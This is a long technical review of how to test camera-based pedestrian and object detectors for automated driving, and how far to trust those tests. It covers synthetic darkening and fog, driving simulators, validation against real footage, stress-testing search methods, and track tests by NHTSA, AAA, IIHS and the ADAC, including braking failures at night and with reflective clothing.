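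A network of this kind processes an image through layers of feature maps, grids of numbers that each respond to a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge or a pair of legs. The researchers traced each map's activity back to the pixels that caused it. They counted a map as active for a pedestrian if its average activity was higher in the lower part of the person's box than in the whole image. They then selected ten maps that responded mainly to the lower body. These were active in 80 to 85% of cases without the mask and in 5 to 25% with it.

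A miss rate does not show what a network responds to. Two detectors might both miss 15% of partly hidden people, one because it depends on seeing legs and the other because it needs the outline of the head. The first would do badly on people behind parked cars, and the second on people behind overhanging branches. A tester who knows what the network responds to can decide which occlusions to include in the test data. Burton and colleagues used the result to question whether ordinary test sets are varied enough to find such faults.

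The experiment does not show that the detector fails when legs are hidden, because the paper gives no miss rate for the masked pedestrians. A map that responds to legs should stop responding when the legs are hidden, but the network may have other maps that recognise a head and shoulders. To show that the detector depends on the ten maps, one would have to switch them off and check whether it starts to miss people in full view.

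Two smaller details also cast doubt on the numbers. Judging by the channel numbers and SqueezeNet's design, three of the ten maps are copies of three others that the network passes on to a later layer. The masked figures for one such pair should be about equal, but they are 5% and 25%. The masked percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 600 and the unmasked ones do not, so the two columns probably count different sets of cases.

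Masking only the detected pedestrians also biases any miss rate calculated from the experiment. In the worked example above, the detector lost 90 of the 1,940 people it had found, or 4.6%, while the true rise in the miss rate was 3 points. The experiment leaves out people the detector missed at first but would have found with the mask. A plain patch also has sharp edges and no texture, unlike a car or a pram, so some of the effect may come from the patch itself.

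### Does a darkened photograph resemble night?

Real night scenes have glare from oncoming headlights, pools of light under street lamps, and people lit only from the knees down by low beams. Photographs of them also contain noise and blur from longer exposures. An evenly darkened daytime image has none of these effects unless they are added. It can also be too dark, because the software simulates a camera that keeps its daytime exposure at night.

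In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this question on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, a task closely related to object detection. All the networks were trained on daytime images from Cityscapes. The researchers scored each one on artificially altered Cityscapes images and on real ACDC images of night, fog, rain and snow, then checked whether the networks that did well on one set also did well on the other. They measured this by correlation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

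| Artificial alteration | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The researchers conclude that the average is a reliable stand-in for real conditions, but that fog and brightness are not. The first conclusion is fair if the goal is to choose the more robust of two networks. But artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that the correlations mostly reflect how robust a network is in general, and only partly how realistic the alteration is.

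The figure for night is weaker evidence than it looks. The "brightness" corruption in this set makes images lighter, so its poor match with night doesn't show how well a careful darkening would match. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the networks rank in the same order. If every network lost 5 points in artificial darkness and 35 at night, the correlation would still be 1, but a tester who compared the 5 points with a sensitivity margin would greatly underestimate the loss at night.

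In the drone study, Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran their YOLOv11 detector on real night images, the 300 darkest from another drone dataset, and it found 2 of 759 people. This matches the collapse under artificial darkness, but they had no daytime images of the same places, so unfamiliar streets and smaller people may explain part of the poor result. After they retrained the detector on darkened images, the share of people it found at the strongest artificial darkening rose from 0% to 19%, even though that level was not in its training images. On the real night images, it found 4 of the 759. Good results on artificially darkened images may therefore mean only that the detector has learned to handle artificial darkening.

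A failure on an altered image is more informative than a pass. If a detector misses a person whom anyone can still see in the darkened image, it has a weakness worth investigating, even if the darkening is unrealistic. A pass covers only that alteration at the strengths tested, and a claim about every strength in between needs a different kind of analysis. To check whether a pass reflects performance at night, a tester can record the same streets by day and by night, darken the day images, and compare how much performance several detectors lose on the darkened images and on the real night images. If the loss from darkening is consistently at least as large, the alteration can serve as a quick check on each new software version. Headlights are harder to add to a photograph than to a rendered scene, because where their light falls depends on the scene's three-dimensional shape, which a photograph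 does not contain.

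## What can simulation show, and does it carry over to the road?

A driving simulator stores a street as a three-dimensional model, so it can calculate where headlights fall and how fog hides distant people, then render what a camera would record. A tester can lower the sun or park a van in front of a pedestrian, keep everything else the same, and render the scene again. The simulator also stores every pedestrian's position, so nobody has to draw bounding boxes by hand.

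### One scene, rendered again

The idea fits in one line. In the notation of Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, an image is g(θ, ψ, κ), where g is the simulator, θ is the attribute under test, ψ stands for things that vary from trial to trial, such as the object and the lighting, and κ stands for everything fixed, such as the furniture and the camera. The effect of changing the attribute from θ₀ to θ₁ on the miss rate is then

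effect = average over ψ of [miss in g(θ₁, ψ, κ) − miss in g(θ₀, ψ, κ)],

where a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0.

In a simulator, the tester can set fog to any density, independently of everything else. This meets the two conditions of Raskutti and colleagues that recorded driving tends to fail. It is still unclear whether simulation meets their third condition, which requires rendered fog to harm a detector's performance as much as real fog does.

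Networks trained on photographs often do badly on rendered images, even in good conditions. Ruiz and colleagues rendered 272,000 images of household objects in a kitchen, some with a block sliding between the object and the camera. Two image classifiers that scored 83.1% and 83.2% on photographs scored 27.7% and 22.1% on the rendered images. To reduce the effect of this weakness, the researchers considered only objects that a network recognised in an easy reference view, and measured the share it still recognised after a change such as occlusion. This works for comparing networks but, like masking only the detected pedestrians, it overstates the net loss. It also doesn't fully remove the weakness, because a network that only just recognises a rendered cup will stop recognising it at a lighter occlusion than it would a real one.

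Simulation can help when results from real images contradict each other. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake) tested the detector DETR on photographs with labelled skin tones. Across all the images, DETR detected light-skinned people more often, but in images where everyone had the same skin tone, it detected dark-skinned people more often. The study then ran CARLA with one pedestrian figure at a time, at five levels of fog, reusing random seeds to keep the traffic almost the same. Children were harder to detect. Gender and skin tone made little difference, although the study used only one figure for each skin tone.

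The largest gap in recall between body sizes shrank from 9.5 points in clear air to 5.0 in the densest fog. Fog lowered recall for all body sizes, including children, which left less room for a gap.

The researchers also found a fault in CARLA's cloud setting. It darkens the sky but raises ambient light, so tests that use it don't show how a model performs in dull weather.

### Testing a suspected weakness

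Rendered data can also support a comparison that takes less compute because nothing has to be rendered again. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, trained a network to label every pixel of 7,394 CARLA images and scored it on each of 24,424 pedestrians by how well the labelled pixels overlapped the true ones. CARLA builds its crowds from a small catalogue of figures. The network did worst on figures 9 and 23, so the researchers suspected that it had a weakness in recognising these two.

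To check, they compared each weak figure with the four best ones. They matched every pedestrian in the smaller group with the most similar one in the other group, judged by distance, visible share, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. They discarded pairs that were too different and averaged the score differences of the rest. These average gaps, given below, are on a scale from 0 to 1.

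| Compared with | Figure 9, all | Figure 9, matched | Figure 23, all | Figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Figure 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Figure 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Figure 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

After matching, figure 23 was still weak, but the weakness of figure 9 almost disappeared. Figure 9 apparently scored badly because it often stood in difficult places. Figure 4 pedestrians that resembled a figure 9 pedestrian in position and visibility scored 0.41 on average, while the other figure 4 pedestrians scored 0.60. Generating more training images of figure 9 would therefore be a waste of effort, but it might help for figure 23.

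Matching can hide a real weakness, though, if it uses a feature that depends on the figure. If figure 9 were a child, it would cover fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. Matching on pixels would then compare it with adults further away, and the result would leave out the harm that comes from being small. Gannamaneni and colleagues also scored the network on its own training images and left out pedestrians it had missed completely, so the result concerns how well it outlined people it had found. Swapping the figure and rendering the scene again would avoid having to choose matching features, but they considered that too computationally demanding for a large dataset.

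### Five detectors approach a stop sign

The NIST study by Vassilev and colleagues did render every combination. Its pass mark comes from the distance a car needs to stop:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour (48.3 km/h), with a one-second reaction and a dry road (f = 0.75), this gives just under 26 metres, and the researchers used 25.55. On a wet road with f = 0.25 it gives 50.7 metres. They nevertheless kept 25.55 metres in every simulated scenario, including heavy rain, so a scenario that passes in the rain may still leave the car about 25 metres short.

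The five detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. Any confidence below 0.20 counted as zero, so the required average of 0.75 was strict. If one detector missed the sign, the other four had to average 0.94.

In the first round, the researchers used three values each for cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, giving 243 kinds of weather. They combined each with four scenes: a clear view of the sign, an ambulance hiding a little of it, an ambulance hiding more, and a fire engine behind it. The study calls the last scene high occlusion, although the fire engine doesn't hide the sign and only makes it harder to pick out. Every fog level occurs with the same 324 combinations of the other settings, so those settings can't confound a comparison between fog levels. YOLOv8's average confidence fell with each increase in fog in all four scenes. Its confidence varied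 most in the thickest fog with the sun below the horizon. The harm was also greater at longer distances, where the sign is small in the image.

A second round of 1,056 scenarios covered the full range of each weather setting and added trees, bushes, poles and altered signs. These are some of the failures that the researchers describe:

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it stays above 0.75 |
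|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, clear day | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Ambulance, rainy night | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Ambulance, rainy day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Ambulance, night with cloud, rain and fog | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree, dusk with heavy rain and fog | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the ambulance scenes, occlusion alone caused nearly all of the delay in recognition. Bad weather delayed it by another metre or two, which the car covers in about 0.15 seconds. In the scene with the tree, the average rose above 0.75 at 19.5 metres and then fell again, so a car that had started to brake might have stopped braking.

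These scenes are examples of failure, so they cannot show how much weather and occlusion reinforce each other in general. Measuring that requires four results for each pair of attributes (neither, each alone, and both), averaged over the other settings, and the grid contains them all. Its results for cloud need careful interpretation, because the study used cloud to dim the scene, while Pathiraja and colleagues found that cloud in CARLA brightens it.

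The researchers also drove a real car twice towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 mph, the average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of about 6 metres. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 metres, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

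Vassilev and colleagues take this as support for the simulation, and the late recognition and sudden drops do look like those in CARLA. But they made only one run at each speed and none past an unobstructed sign, so the test does not measure the effect of the person. It also does not show whether the higher speed, the person's position or something else caused the difference between the runs. They describe the check as qualitative and note that CARLA simplifies weather and renders no motion blur, which matters more as speed rises.

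### When all five agree

The study uses the standard deviation of the detectors' confidence scores as a warning sign. Suppose three detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and two report nothing. The average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Disagreement like this shows, without any labels, that some of the detectors must be wrong, so it is useful both for choosing test scenes and as an alarm while driving.

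Agreement is much weaker evidence. If all five detectors miss the sign, the standard deviation is zero, as it would be if there were no sign. This happened in the real car at 25 mph, where all the detectors missed the sign until it was too late to stop comfortably. It also happened in simulation with the altered sign, where the average fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 between 34.5 and 31.5 metres and the spread narrowed. Vassilev and colleagues call a low average with a low spread a mark of systemic failure.

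The five detectors are also not fully independent, because all were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and probably share its gaps. If COCO has few stop signs behind people, all five may miss them, and a sixth detector trained on COCO would add little. All five can also agree with high confidence and be wrong, for instance if they detect a stop sign printed on an advertisement. A tester therefore needs the sign's true position to count misses and can't use the spread across detectors as a miss rate.

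### Does the simulator get the effects right?

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways of validating simulated conditions. Direct evaluation compares the conditions themselves, such as the sizes and speeds of raindrops, with real measurements. Indirect evaluation compares a system's behavior in simulated and real conditions. A sensitivity claim requires indirect evaluation of the change in miss rate caused by each attribute, because a simulator can reproduce the average score correctly but get these changes wrong.

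*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* is a 2024 study by Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO. They filmed a junction in Eindhoven in four conditions and rebuilt it in a game engine, with street lamps, headlights, reflections on the wet road and motion blur. They then ran a small and a large version of YOLOv8 on 60 real and 1,000 simulated images per condition and measured average precision.

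| Detector and images | Day, dry | Day, rain | Night, dry | Night, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Small, simulated | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Large, real | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Large, simulated | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Darkness lowered the small detector's score by 0.03 in reality and by 0.19 in the simulation. Rain at night lowered it by another 0.11 in reality, but in the simulation the detector scored slightly better with rain than without. It did worst on rainy nights in reality but on dry nights in the simulation. The large detector shows the same pattern. Its scores for rainy nights, 0.61 and 0.59, are close only because the simulation made darkness too harmful and rain harmless.

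The large detector's misses show the same pattern. In the real videos it missed 18% of vehicles on a dry day, 22% on a dry night and 35% on a rainy night, compared with 20%, 37% and 33% in simulation. Darkness therefore added 4 percentage points to the miss rate in reality and 17 in simulation. With 201 labelled vehicles on the real dry night, the 95% interval for the 4 points runs from about −3 to 11 even if every vehicle counts as independent evidence, so the simulated 17 is too high. The real figures are also an imperfect reference, because each condition comes from a single video and traffic at 11 pm differs from traffic in the afternoon.

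Differences in labelling can also create a false gap between real and simulated results. Fokkinga and colleagues compared real street scenes from KITTI with computer-generated copies. In a crowded city scene, people had labelled 2,898 vehicles, but the simulator had labelled 5,327, many of them almost completely hidden behind others. The large detector missed 12% of the vehicles in the real set and 32% in the simulated set. Comparing occlusion effects across the two sets would overstate the simulated effect unless both followed the same rule about which hidden vehicles count.

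Newer work also finds that simulated conditions differ from real ones in ways that affect detectors. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) trained detectors on artificial fog and tested them in real fog, where they did slightly worse than a detector trained only in clear weather. The drone detector retrained on darkened images barely improved at night. Both studies altered photographs, so their results may not hold for every renderer.

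A gap between simulated and real data may have a mundane cause. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examined simulated copies of two real sites with roadside lidar. The copies had no walking pedestrians and about 220,000 points per frame instead of 50,000. Their objects were smaller and sparser than real ones, and at one site the simulated sensor was in the wrong place. Correcting such differences improved detection on real validation data, but typically only a quarter to three quarters of the improvement carried over to the test data. A correction tuned on one set of recordings should therefore be checked on another.

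A high agreement rate also doesn't show that failures found in simulation occur in reality. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) rebuilt 53 rendered scenes of a car's interior in a real vehicle, and the model under test was right in both or wrong in both for 89% of the features compared. That is encouraging for early testing. But a model would also reach 89% if, out of 100 answers, six were wrong only in simulation, five were wrong only in the real car and the rest were right in both, and then none of its simulated failures would occur in reality. Studies should therefore report the share of simulated failures that recur in the real car alongside the agreement rate.

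To validate a simulator for a sensitivity claim, a tester would film the same streets in the reference condition and in each test condition, rebuild them in the simulator, and compare the rise in miss rate for each attribute between the real and simulated footage, using one labelling rule and one confidence threshold. The tester should use several detectors, because a simulator may be accurate for one and inaccurate for another. The error in the simulated effect has to be small compared with the sensitivity margin. If the margin is 0.6 points, a simulator that misjudges the effect of darkness by 13 points cannot support the claim. An overestimate is at least on the safe side, but the Eindhoven simulation overestimated the effect of darkness and underestimated that of rain at night, so no single correction factor would fix it. A simulator that is accurate for darkness may also be inaccurate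 for fog, because the renderer produces fog in a different way.

*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides data for part of this work: recordings of real snow, fog and strong light around Beijing, and clean recordings with simulated versions of these conditions applied. The clean and bad-weather drives show different scenes, so the comparison may be confounded.

### Grids, random draws and searches

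A full grid is the natural way to test a few attributes together because it includes every combination of the chosen values, but it grows very fast. Using five values instead of three for each weather setting would increase the 972 scenarios to 12,500, and Vassilev and colleagues name this growth as the main limitation of their design. A coarse grid can also miss a narrow weakness, such as sensitivity to glare that occurs only when the sun is a few degrees above the road.

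A simulation grid gives every combination of conditions equal weight, so the share of its scenarios that fail is not the failure rate on the road. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clear air and 60% in dense fog. On a grid with equal numbers of each, it misses 32.5%. If only 1% of encounters on the road happen in dense fog and the rest in clear air, it misses 5.55% there.

Random sampling avoids this if the tester draws scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in the operational design domain. The share of runs that fail then estimates the failure rate in the simulated world, with an ordinary confidence interval, however many attributes vary. But rare combinations of attributes hardly ever come up, and the number of runs needed grows as the failure rate falls.

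Search methods instead use the result of each run to choose a scenario more likely to cause a failure, perhaps with thicker fog or a van parked closer to the crossing. The 2026 study of car interiors found that this uncovered substantially more failures than random testing. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied this method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit comparing an old and a new version of a detector. Because detailed simulators are slow, *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first found failures in a crude simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one. This took far fewer steps in the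 detailed simulator than searching there from the start.

Suppose that random testing finds two failures in 1,000 runs and a search finds 200 in the same number. The 20% failure rate measures how well the search works, because a better algorithm would raise it without any change in the detector. A search that finds no failures would not prove that there are none, since it may have tested the wrong conditions.

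*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, 2020) argues that the most likely failure gives a bound, because every other failure is at most as likely. If the search has found the most likely failure, its probability bounds that of each other failure, but not the total probability of failure. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the total is about 0.5%.

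Importance sampling combines the efficiency of a search with a usable rate. The tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, but from known probabilities, and corrects for it afterwards. With p(x) as the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) as its probability in the test, the estimate is

failure rate = average over all runs of [p(x) / q(x) if the run fails, 0 if it does not].

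Suppose one encounter in 1,000 on the road is with a van in dense fog, and the tester uses that scenario in half of 10,000 runs. The detector fails in 500 of these 5,000 runs and in 5 of the other 5,000, so the raw failure rate is about 5%. To correct for the oversampling of fog, the tester weights each failure in fog by 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and each other failure by 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. The estimated failure rate on the road is then (500 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998) / 10,000, or 0.11%. Every scenario in which the detector can fail on the road must have some chance of being drawn, or the estimate will omit those failures.

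Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, used this method on an automatic braking system with a camera detector and obtained accurate failure probabilities from a manageable number of runs. They replaced the detector with a perception error model, a statistical stand-in that reproduces its errors, because simulated images are less realistic than camera images. This removes the need for realistic images, but the result then depends on how accurately the model reproduces the detector's errors. If the model's misses in fog are too rare, or end after one frame when real ones last for seconds, the calculated failure rate will be too low.

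## What do tests with real cars at night and in bad weather show?

On a closed track, a tester can drive a production car towards a dummy and see whether it stops. This uses the real camera, headlights and software, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of a model. Most of these tests cover pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver when the car is about to hit a pedestrian and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Every car newly registered in Germany has needed this function since July 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*.

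### What a braking test measures

A braking test measures the whole system, not the detector alone. For the car to stop, the detector has to find the pedestrian in enough frames, the tracker has to keep following them, the software has to predict that the car and the pedestrian will cross paths, and the brakes and tyres have to slow the car in time. A collision doesn't show which of these steps failed or came too late. Radar can also make up for a camera detector that missed the pedestrian in half the frames, so a stop doesn't show that the detector works well.

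Carmakers also choose how sure the software must be before it brakes, because braking unnecessarily can cause a rear-end collision. Two cars with the same detector can therefore get different test results. But the test counts encounters, the unit that matters for safety, so persistent misses show up as collisions.

Whether the car hits the dummy is a crude outcome, though. Suppose that a car would normally stop just short of the dummy, and that poor light delays its braking by t seconds. It then hits the dummy at

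impact speed = √(2 × a × v × t),

where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. For a car that travels at 40 km/h and brakes at 9 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds leads to an impact at 23 km/h. The same delay might make no difference at 25 km/h, where the car has distance to spare. Impact speeds or warning times therefore give more information about sensitivity than a count of collisions, especially if there are only a few runs.

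### Headlights and street lamps

Crash records suggest that darkness removes most of the benefit of pedestrian braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found that these systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% (cited in IIHS, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025), but the effect was negligible on dark roads (Claims Journal, *IIHS*, 2025). Unlike crash records, track tests can separate the effect of darkness from accompanying factors such as faster traffic or tired drivers.

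Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reports tests that the US road safety agency NHTSA supervised in 2020. Eleven cars from model year 2020 drove at 40 km/h on a track without street lamps towards an adult dummy that was crossing the road, standing in the lane or walking away from the car. The testers recorded whether the collision warning came on, which depends less on the brakes than a full stop does. The counts below are the number of runs with a warning, combined across all the dummy's movements.

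| Car | Daylight | Dark, low beam | Dark, high beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 21 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 15 |
| 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 11 | 16 of 16 | 7 of 13 | 20 of 20 |
| 6 | 18 of 19 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 13 |
| 8 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 17 |
| All eleven cars | 174 of 190 | 102 of 152 | 159 of 191 |

Across all eleven cars, the share of runs without a warning was 8% by day, 33% at night on low beam and 17% at night on high beam. The cars differed widely. Darkness had no effect on car 1, while cars 6 and 8 gave no warnings at all on low beam. Hsu concludes that the results on high beam are similar to those by day. That holds for most of the cars, but car 8 gave a warning in all 18 runs by day and in only 5 of 17 on high beam.

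A count of warnings can still make a car look less sensitive than it is. By day, car 11 warned on average 1.65 seconds before the expected collision when the dummy crossed from the near side, and 1.29 seconds before when it crossed from the far side. On low beam, the averages were 0.18 and 0.06 seconds. At 40 km/h the car covers two metres in 0.18 seconds, so these warnings came too late to be of use, but the table still counts them.

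Hsu also tested statistically whether each car responded the same way to crossing pedestrians and to those standing or walking in the lane. On low beam, cars 6 and 8 were perfectly consistent (P = 1) because they gave no warning in either case. A system that always fails also has low sensitivity, so low sensitivity is worthless without a low miss rate.

The owners' manuals were a poor guide to these weaknesses. Six of the eleven listed darkness as a limitation, including those for cars 1 and 10, although both cars gave a warning in every run on low beam. The manual for car 6 listed small children, luggage and severe weather, but not darkness.

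Newer cars do much better at night. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested the 2024 Honda Accord and the 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 at 25 mph (40 km/h) with a robotic adult dummy that crossed in front of them. These are newer versions of the cars it tested in 2019, according to 105.9 The Brew's *AAA Tests Automatic Braking Technology* (2025). The cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night-time runs, up from 0% in 2019, AAA (2025) reports.

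Testing successors of the same cars rules out the explanation that AAA picked better brands the second time. But four cars are a small sample, and an average of 60% could come from two cars that always stopped, one that stopped in 40% of runs and one that never did. The cars also collided in the other 40% of runs, which is far above the limit a driverless car would need to meet. These systems support a driver who is supposed to be braking already, but that support would help most in the dark, when more than 75% of US pedestrian deaths happen, according to AAA.

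More light does not always help cars avoid pedestrians. In January 2025 IIHS published tests of three 2023 models, the Honda CR-V, the Mazda CX-5 and the Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 mph towards a dummy that crossed at a right angle. According to Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, IIHS ran the tests with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crosswalk, and with 20 lux, the federal recommendation. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester hit it once.

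Smith (2025) reports in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* that the CX-5 slowed down much more with 10 lux of added light but did much worse with 20. A test at only 0 and 10 lux would have suggested that the CX-5 needs brighter streets. One possible cause is a loss of contrast. A pedestrian lit only by headlights is often brighter than the road behind, but a street lamp also brightens the road, so at some light level the two may look alike to the camera. The braking test cannot confirm this, and with only a few runs per condition, the pattern could also be due to chance.

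### Reflective clothing

IIHS varied the dummy's clothes as well as the light. The CR-V and the CX-5 at least slowed down for a dummy in black clothes, but did not slow at all for one in clothes with reflective strips. The Forester's only collision was also with a dummy in reflective clothing. Most people would expect the opposite, including a tester who sorts pedestrians into "dark" and "bright" clothing and looks for weaknesses in the dark group.

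AAA found a similar problem, but less consistently, when it dressed the dummy in the high-visibility gear that American roadside workers wear. By day, the cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs. At night, the gear's effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. An average over the cars could have shown almost no effect, because a gain in one car would have offset a loss in another.

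In October 2026, the ADAC, Germany's largest automobile club, tested six cars at night: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. According to the ecomento.de article *ADAC-Studie* (2026), the testers first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a dummy without reflective clothing, then repeated the test at that speed with the dummy in different clothes.

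| Dummy | Result at the car's reference speed |
|---|---|
| Adult in a plain high-visibility vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
| Adult in standard reflective workwear | Almost all cars reacted far too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothes | All six cars recognised the child |
| Child in reflective clothes with a school bag | Almost every car failed |

The ADAC's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), calls the result a dangerous safety gap. The CLA was the only car to recognise the child in reflective clothes who ran into the road from behind a parked car. But with the workwear it sometimes warned late or braked only partially, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*.

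This is close to a paired test, since the car, the road and the speed stay the same and only the clothes change. But at the highest speed a car can handle, even a small delay leads to a collision, so the test exaggerates small effects. A car may also have stopped only by chance in a few runs at the reference speed, and would fail in the next with the same clothes. The vest result is evidence against both explanations, because all six cars stopped again at the same speed. Reactions that came far too late, or never, also suggest a large effect.

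The child's clothes and school bag changed together, so the test does not show which of the two mattered. The results also cannot be used to rank the cars, because each had its own reference speed. A car with a low reference speed might stop for the workwear at that speed and still be worse than one that fails at a higher speed.

Both IIHS and the ADAC suspect that the position of the reflective strips causes the problem. David Kidd of IIHS says that strips on moving arms and legs help drivers recognise a walking person but probably confused the cars' sensors. The ADAC's experts suspect strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, and think the fault lies in the software that classifies what the sensors detect. The problem occurred both in cars with only cameras and in cars with cameras and radar. The guess about position fits the result for the vest, which has no strips on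 the legs. Putting the same strips on the jacket alone and then on the trousers alone would test it directly.

No law requires cars to pass this test. Until 2025, a carmaker that tested darkness, distance and occlusion thoroughly could easily have missed the weakness, because clothing would have been one of dozens of attributes. Clothing mattered more here than the attributes such a carmaker would have tested, since all six cars could cope with darkness at their reference speed. Neither the ADAC nor AAA advises people to stop wearing reflective clothing, which makes them easier for human drivers to see.

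### Fog and rain in a hall

Outdoor tests have to wait for the right weather, which is never exactly the same twice. For a test published in April 2026, the ADAC used a hall of about 1,600 square metres in Roding, Bavaria, where machines produce rain and fog of chosen strength. Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes* describes a scenario in which a lamp behind the fog imitated a low sun. Six cars drove at 30 km/h towards either an adult dummy crossing at 5 km/h or a stationary dummy car with its rear lights on. Each scenario had three runs, or two if the first two agreed. That is enough to expose gross failures but not to measure a failure rate.

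Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?* reports an overall score of 92% for the Mercedes CLA, which has radar and a camera, and 88% for the Nio EL6, which adds lidar. The Tesla Model Y scored 78% with cameras alone, and the Subaru Impreza scored 77% with a stereo camera. The BYD Seal came last with 38%. The VW T-Roc has radar and a camera like the CLA but scored only 65%, so the type of sensor clearly doesn't determine how well a car copes with fog and rain.

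No car passed every scenario, and dense fog was the hardest condition for almost all of them. Although the Nio has lidar, it reacted too weakly or not at all when visibility was below 20 metres, because fog droplets also reflect laser light. In the harder scenarios, the Tesla warned the driver but did not brake. The Seal hardly reacted in heavy rain or dense fog and did not warn the driver that its systems were impaired, whereas the Impreza switched its system off and reported that it had done so.

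Each score combines light fog, dense fog, rain and glare into one number, so it does not measure sensitivity. For a safety analysis, it would be more useful to compare the impact speeds in each condition with those in clear air.

At this speed, fog also leaves a car little spare distance in which to stop. The stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used for the stop sign gives 13 metres at 30 km/h on a dry road, assuming a one-second reaction time. With their value for a wet road, it gives 23 metres. If fog hides everything beyond 20 metres, a car with such poor grip would hit a stationary object even if its detector worked perfectly, although automatic systems usually react in less than a second. At 50 km/h, the stopping distance is 27 metres even on a dry road. Only a recording of the detector's output would show whether it finds the dummy as soon as the fog allows.

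The CLA, the best car in the test, stopped for obstacles in dense fog. In light fog with rain, it recognised the crossing pedestrian and began to brake, but then stopped braking for no apparent reason. A test of only the extremes would miss this kind of fault, and a tester might assume that the car could handle anything milder than dense fog. This is a single case, so it may be a rare fault that could occur in any weather.

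### Detection distance on a rainy test track

The CVPR 2026 paper *Perception Characteristics Distance* tests the detector separately, in rain sprayed over the road by towers 10 metres apart at the Virginia Smart Roads test facility. The researchers used rain rates of 20 millimetres per hour, which they call heavy, and 40, which they call excessive, and checked both with a laser instrument that measures raindrops. Both rates are far higher than any that Kuznietsov and colleagues found for their nuScenes scenes.

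An instrumented car drove at 10 to 55 mph past a red sedan and a pedestrian dummy placed one lane to the side, while a satellite positioning system recorded the distances. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain. The poncho made the dummy easier to see, so the researchers kept it on in dry weather too, to avoid confounding its effect with that of rain.

The measure in the paper's title is the greatest distance at which a detector still finds an object reliably. For each image, the researchers multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one, which gives a score between 0 and 1. They then choose a minimum score q and a probability p:

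distance = the largest x for which P(score at x metres ≥ q) ≥ p.

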